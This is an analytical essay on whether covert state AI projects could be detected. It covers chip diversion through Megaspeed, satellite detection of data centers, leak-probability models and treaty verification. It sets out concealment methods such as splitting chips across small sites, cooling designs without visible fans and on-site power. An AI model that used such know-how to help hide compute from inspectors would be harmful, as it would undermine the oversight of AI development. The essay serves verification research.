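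Strider's $3.6 billion figure is more than 13 times the value of the servers and modules in the Reuters filings, but it is not an estimate of chip spending. Outsiders cannot check how Strider chose the companies or whether it counted money more than once as it passed between them. Public funding is also common among Chinese data centers, and at least one investor in this case is easy to find, a fund backed by the Shanghai government that once held shares in Shanghai Century Longteng.

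According to the *Times*, the research did not establish that the military had used computing power from these data centers. The best evidence would be the operators' customer lists and records of what ran on the machines, but lenders don't have to register either. After years of military-civil fusion, a Chinese data center backed by state investors and a defense group's leasing arm could be serving the military or a commercial customer such as a video-game company.

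### The alleged spy agency campaign

On November 21 the *New York Times* reported that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group on chips under the ministry's head, Chen Yixin. The newspaper's sources, serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, said the group helped Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, and gathered intelligence on the semiconductor industry. They said the campaign had gone on for at least two years.

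If this is right, some of what looks like smuggling for profit was part of a covert state program. Unlike the loan filings, though, this evidence comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts readers can't check as they could check a serial number. Some of these officials also serve governments that are trying to keep chips out of China. Their account is more credible because they come from three continents, but allied agencies share intelligence, so they may all have been repeating one source.

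Chen's public statements are consistent with the account, but they don't show that he set up a smuggling operation. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly called the campaign against Western technology restrictions an important responsibility of his agency.

It is also unclear whether the working group, if it exists, had anything to do with Megaspeed or the Century companies. The *Times* reports that American intelligence officials determined that Alice Huang had given information to the ministry. China has rejected the espionage allegations as "pure fabrication". Even if the officials are right, that doesn't show that the companies bought servers on the ministry's orders. The *Financial Times* found that the companies made billions by moving Nvidia chips into China, so they had reason enough to do it without the ministry's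 instructions.

### From suspicion to blacklist

The American government noticed Megaspeed long before the reporters found the servers. A joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the main dates:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
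- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason given in the rule, which was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Commerce did not say in the rule that any diversion had taken place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

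The rule lists "7Road International" as an alias for Megaspeed, which matches the name of the gaming company in Reuters' corporate records. Two independent sources therefore agree on where Megaspeed came from. None of the Chinese companies that held the servers is among the seven.

A criminal case in Singapore may be connected to Megaspeed. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged the Chinese citizen Li Ming and others with fraud. They allege that he told an American supplier that some Nvidia servers were for his company in Singapore, but that the servers went on to Malaysia and then to a destination prosecutors have not identified. The charges do not name Megaspeed, but people familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that Li took part in major decisions there. His lawyers declined to comment.

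Century Litong began leasing the servers in May 2024, up to two and a half years before the public learned of them. Part of that delay is probably because few outsiders had a reason to search a Chinese credit registry for a little-known server company until the spying allegations made Alice Huang famous.

### Why the loans left a trail

Century Litong borrowed to buy expensive computers instead of paying the full price upfront. Servers are easy to move, and a dishonest borrower could pledge the same ones to two banks. Registering a claim protects the lender, but only if the entry describes the equipment well enough to identify it. The filings therefore contain serial numbers, values and addresses, even though Century Litong might have preferred to leave them out.

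Other records of the loans include Lettall's disclosures, which reported that it had guaranteed some of Century Litong's leases. An earlier disclosure, from 2023, listed the Shanghai center as a place where Century Litong rented out servers.

A state that paid cash would not have left these records. It could easily have afforded the $270 million, which is less than half the price of the El Capitan supercomputer. Reporters would have had no serial numbers to look up, and the company registers would have shown them only a group of related firms, not what was in the buildings.

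But paying cash in Shanghai would not have erased the records kept by the companies that made and sold the servers. Commerce opened its investigation without any known use of the credit registry, and it could require Nvidia to produce sales records. Because those records are private, a cash purchase would have hidden the servers much better from open-source observers than from the American government. If the state had bought Chinese-made chips, foreign investigators would have lost access to the seller's records too.

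## How easily each sign is hidden, compared with computing hardware

Scher treats hardware as the one physically visible part of an AI project because even a state that paid cash for domestically made chips would have to house, power and cool them. The earlier cases suggest that how easily a sign can be hidden depends at least as much on its size as on its kind. A data center with a million chips and a team of several thousand people are both very hard to hide, but a small team with a small computer could probably escape notice.

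### The cases side by side

Each rating below is based on one or two cases, so the table is better for comparing the signs than for predicting how long a new project would stay secret.

| Sign | Ease of suppression | Cost to the program | Who can still see it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Hard for thousands of people: the Soviet Union built ten closed cities to do it | High: some prominent scientists left Arzamas-16 to keep their Moscow permits | People who leave, such as the German specialists | About a year for the uranium team at Elektrostal; 44 years before Soviet newspapers reported on Arzamas-16 |
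| Funding | Easy in a big budget: "Expediting Production" hid $800 million for the atomic bomb | Low at first, but weak oversight let the NRO pile up $1 billion in unspent money | Lenders' employees, as at BNL in Atlanta | 18 months for BNL's industrial loans; about ten years for the NRO's name |
| Publications | Easy by order: useful Soviet papers had dried up by 1948 | Moderate: Clifford Cocks got no public credit for his encryption method until 1997 | Specialists who notice a gap, as Flerov did | 24 years for Cocks's method, which GCHQ then disclosed itself |
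| Data | Easy for records the state owns: China's registry rules let agencies leave many out | Low in money, though Chinese police video mainly helped companies recognize faces | Companies that sell access to their models, such as Anthropic | Before release for MiniMax's copying; up to seven years for Chinese police contracts |
| Corporate identity | Easy for a few years: Nettrix traded for five before the United States listed it | Low: Aivres kept its offices and staff under the new name | Readers of old filings, such as Sugon's 2014 list of employees | More than four years before the press reported on Nettrix |
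| Computing hardware | Hard at large scale: the NSA built its 65-megawatt Utah center openly | High if buried, judging by Israel's separation plant six stories underground | Satellite operators, lenders and manufacturers, as with the Century companies' servers | Up to two and a half years for Century Litong's servers |

A government can easily suppress records that only its own officials keep, but this gets harder once an outsider has a copy. Iraq, for example, could silence its own officials but not the American employees of an Italian bank, and the Chinese developers who copied Anthropic's models could not erase Anthropic's logs.

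People are the most expensive sign to hide because they can leave and take what they know with them. The Soviet Union kept them from leaving, which meant paying for whole cities to house them.

The delays in the last column depend partly on how hard anyone was looking. Few people were checking on Nettrix, while Anthropic had a reason to look because it had its own business to protect.

### Fans, generators and substations

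Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center gives a rough measure of the computers inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation as the three features that together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories.

Epoch AI's analysts count and measure the fans in satellite photographs because the number and size of the fans are closely related to how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the analysts calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. In other cases, their estimates were 77 to 118 percent of a figure from another source.

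The method works only if the analysts recognize the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although a single data center can hold tens of thousands of chips. A state that wanted to hide a data center could copy that design, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space.

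In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that small sites are invisible. The paper also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters a lot when searching a whole country. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 of them.

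Koopmanschap and Barten therefore add that a row of cooling towers looks odd next to a small building. A data center with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove that much heat. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

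Their estimates for other sizes, published in July 2026, show how quickly this clue disappears:

| H100-equivalents | Power, in megawatts | Cooling equipment | If nobody hides the site | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 | As at 10,000, but much more of it | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Nobody can fully rule it out |
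| 1,000 | About 1 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside |

Power use is a weaker clue than cooling. Unlike an office building, a data center draws nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. At 0.1 megawatts, a data center could be mistaken for any of millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

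Observers also need the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much. But a site with its own power plant would still give off heat, which is why Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising. An underground site might escape infrared imaging too. Seismic sensors could pick up its fans and compressors, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a site.

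A cluster of 10,000 H100s is still worth hiding. Under the assumptions used earlier for El Capitan, it could train a model like the largest Llama 3 in about 110 days. But Colossus 2, in Memphis, has nearly 150 times as much capacity, equivalent to about 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A hidden cluster of fixed size therefore falls further behind the leaders each year, though better algorithms let it do more with the same chips.

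### How much of the world's hardware outsiders have found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) began a public survey of large AI data centers. By September 2026 the survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. In the latest update, from December 3, Epoch AI puts the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The survey now includes 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten still cited a figure of 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

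The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden. The survey concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many ordinary data centers that nobody is trying to conceal.

The analysts rarely start from a satellite photograph. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a database or a social media post, and then look for it from above. They learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, for example. They found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance in images of an Ohio business park, but they were searching that area for a Meta data center. A covert project would suppress the announcements first, and observers would then have to search without knowing which county to look in. The physical footprint is much more useful when an indirect sign has already narrowed the search.

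Only three of the survey's 86 sites in September were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images of one of these sites, in Inner Mongolia, to date the opening of one building to June 2025. Colored smears on the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. Water vapor above the towers in March 2026 suggested that they were still running. At another building, parked cars helped confirm that work had begun.

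The chips inside are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu rose from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents on November 1, 2026, then fell to 53,000 five days later. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had revised its view of which chips Huawei had installed. Someone who knew a site's power draw to within 1 percent could therefore still be wrong about its computing capacity by nearly half.

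A state could also divide its chips among many buildings. As an invented example, suppose observers have a 90 percent chance of finding a site with 10,000 chips, but only a 5 percent chance of finding one with 1,000. If the state splits 10,000 chips equally among ten sites and each discovery is independent, observers have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one site and almost no chance of finding all ten.

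Finding one site might lead investigators to others that share its supplier or directors. Ten sites also need ten sets of leases, guards and technicians, and training across distant buildings is slower unless the connections are very fast. Koopmanschap and Barten expect newer methods that need less communication to make training across sites easier.

Ownership records set only a loose limit on how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of these chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would still be more than twice as many as OpenAI planned for its Abilene site.

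### How little silence proves

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a secret AI program, then looks for unusual hiring and finds none. How much should the analyst lower the estimate?

The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the silence is if there is a program with how probable it is if there isn't one. A ratio near zero makes silence strong evidence against a program. A ratio of one makes it worthless. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

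| | Program that doesn't hide its hiring | Program that does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the analyst sees unusual hiring if the program exists | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of seeing it in other cases | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 20 ÷ 90 = 0.22 | 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 |
| Probability of a program after silence | 5% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio of unusual hiring | 80 ÷ 10 = 8 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 |
| Probability of a program after unusual hiring | 67% | 33% |

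To get the probability after silence, the analyst converts 20 percent into odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of about 0.056, a probability of 5 percent. If concealment succeeds, the odds fall only to 0.22, a probability of 18 percent, so the analyst learns almost nothing from the silence.

Concealment also weakens the evidence an analyst does see. A burst of hiring would raise the estimate to 67 percent for a program that makes no effort to hide, but only to 33 percent for one that does, because a larger share of the visible bursts would then come from shopping apps and banks.

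The analyst usually won't know which column applies. Finding no sign of hiring mainly rules out programs that don't hide it. If half of all such programs do hide it, the estimated chance that a program exists falls from 20 to 12 percent, and concealed programs account for four fifths of that 12 percent.

Checking more signs helps less than it seems to. If checks for five independent signs each found nothing, with a ratio of 0.89 for each, the estimate would again fall from 20 to about 12 percent. But one security service may well have suppressed all five signs, in which case checking the last four adds very little.

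Not finding a giant data center is better evidence that none exists than not finding a small cluster. If satellites would find a giant site 95 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of cases where there is none, not finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. For a 1,000-chip cluster that they would find only 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.96. American inspectors saw no reprocessing plant at Dimona in 1967, but the staff had spent weeks preparing the site for their visit. The inspectors should have given their failure to see a plant a ratio much closer to one than they did.

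### Five thousand people for five years

Even a security service that suppresses every record has to worry about its own employees. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret, mainly to test popular conspiracy theories such as the claim that the moon landings were fake. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is

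L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The chance that nobody talks in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out: the NSA surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and an FBI scandal over unreliable forensic evidence. Each estimate is the value that gives an even chance of exposure by the time the secret came out. The NSA case, in which 30,000 people kept the secret for six years, gives the lowest estimate, about 4.09 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over the same length of time, gives about 245 in a million.

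For a covert AI project with 5,000 staff, the lowest figure works out as follows:

1. The chance that somebody exposes the project in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^5000, or about 2.0 percent.
2. Over five years this adds up to 5 × 0.0202, or 0.101.
3. The chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.101), or about 10 percent.

With the FBI figure, the same calculation gives 97 percent. A government can't use a model with results ranging from 10 to 97 percent to predict whether its project would stay secret, but the range does show how much secrecy depends on the people involved.

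Critics often note that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true leak rate may be lower. It could also be higher, because Grimes counted 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole workforce, and far fewer employees can have known about the surveillance program. If 3,000 knew, the rate per informed person would be ten times as high, and the result for the AI project would rise from 10 to 60 percent.

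The model also assumes that everyone has the same probability, *p*, of talking and that *p* never changes. A Soviet bomb designer behind a double fence and an American contractor with a passport would not have the same *p*. When people who know the secret die or retire, the formula can also give a lower probability that the secret has already come out, which is impossible. This problem does not affect a project with a steady staff.

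It is also unclear what counts as exposure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* mentions more than 1,500 leaks from the Manhattan Project. With 120,000 employees over about three years, that is roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest rate. Many were presumably loose talk that went no further, and most of Congress never learned about the bomb. The officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had prevented any substantial espionage, but the project's security staff had missed a few serious leaks.

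A serious leak usually requires someone who understands the project. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a random sample of whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases. Over 90 percent were insiders, and roughly 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Withholding information from junior staff would therefore not remove the most likely sources. But notable cases may overrepresent senior people, because a journalist is more likely to believe an executive than a technician.

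Rewards might encourage more whistleblowers. Scher points to the American financial regulator's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Someone inside a foreign state's secret program would need more than money, so Scher also suggests asylum for the whole family. Baker and colleagues like the simplicity of whistleblower programs but call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. States can also try to deter whistleblowers with long prison sentences, such as the 18 years Mordechai Vanunu received.

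### Optimism at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, is fairly optimistic that governments could catch covert projects if they took the danger seriously enough. Its researchers accept that a treaty's inspectors would miss some chips and some research, but they expect the amount missed to be too small for a serious attempt at superintelligence. They expect this mainly because only a few companies can make advanced chips and only a few people know how to advance the frontier of AI research.

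The number of people with the relevant skills depends on who is counted. The institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and suggests that only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, though including every software engineer would raise the count to tens of millions.

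A large intelligence service could plausibly keep track of 500 well-known people, but not 50,000. A list of 500 would also leave out people who become important later. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work on China's hydrogen bomb, is unlikely to have been on such a list in the 1950s.

If a person on the list disappeared into a suspicious building, a treaty could let inspectors in at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have this right, and the host country cannot refuse. According to Scher, nobody has ever used the right.

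The institute's optimism about chips is less convincing. One guess from its staff is that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Ten thousand is enough for the 110-day training run described above, and 500,000 is about a third of Colossus 2's capacity. The missing chips would presumably be scattered among many owners, and chips wear out, so a single project might never control most of them. But a government that hid its own chips before signing the treaty would not have this problem.

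Research needs far fewer chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances took no more than around 10²¹ calculations, which a server with eight H100s could do in about four days. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold more than 600 times smaller than the 10,000 at which satellites become unreliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips from the factory, however small the cluster they end up in. Inspectors would still have to find the chips already sold.

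A covert team would still have to test its ideas on more chips, which supports the institute's position. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most important advances differ between small and large scale. A team with 10,000 hidden chips could do a lot of this testing, though not at the scale of the leading companies.

Automation may weaken the argument from scarce experts. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. These systems are easy to copy, and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers. Inspectors could monitor them more closely than they could monitor people, because this raises fewer legal and moral objections, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

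A project that needed 500 people instead of 5,000 would also be much less likely to leak. In Grimes's model, the chance of exposure over five years falls from 10 to 1 percent at the lowest leak rate, and from 97 to 44 percent at the highest. Hiring would become a weaker sign too, because the project would recruit fewer people.

Some of the work would move from people to chips, which could make the hardware easier to see, though it is hard to say by how much. Running an existing model takes relatively few chips, and researchers disagree about how far a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge, because once AI systems can do the research, a covert project needs little beyond a data center. Scher remains uncertain whether governments could verify a ban. A project with a few dozen employees and 5,000 chips would have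 very few people who could expose it, and satellites would probably miss it too.
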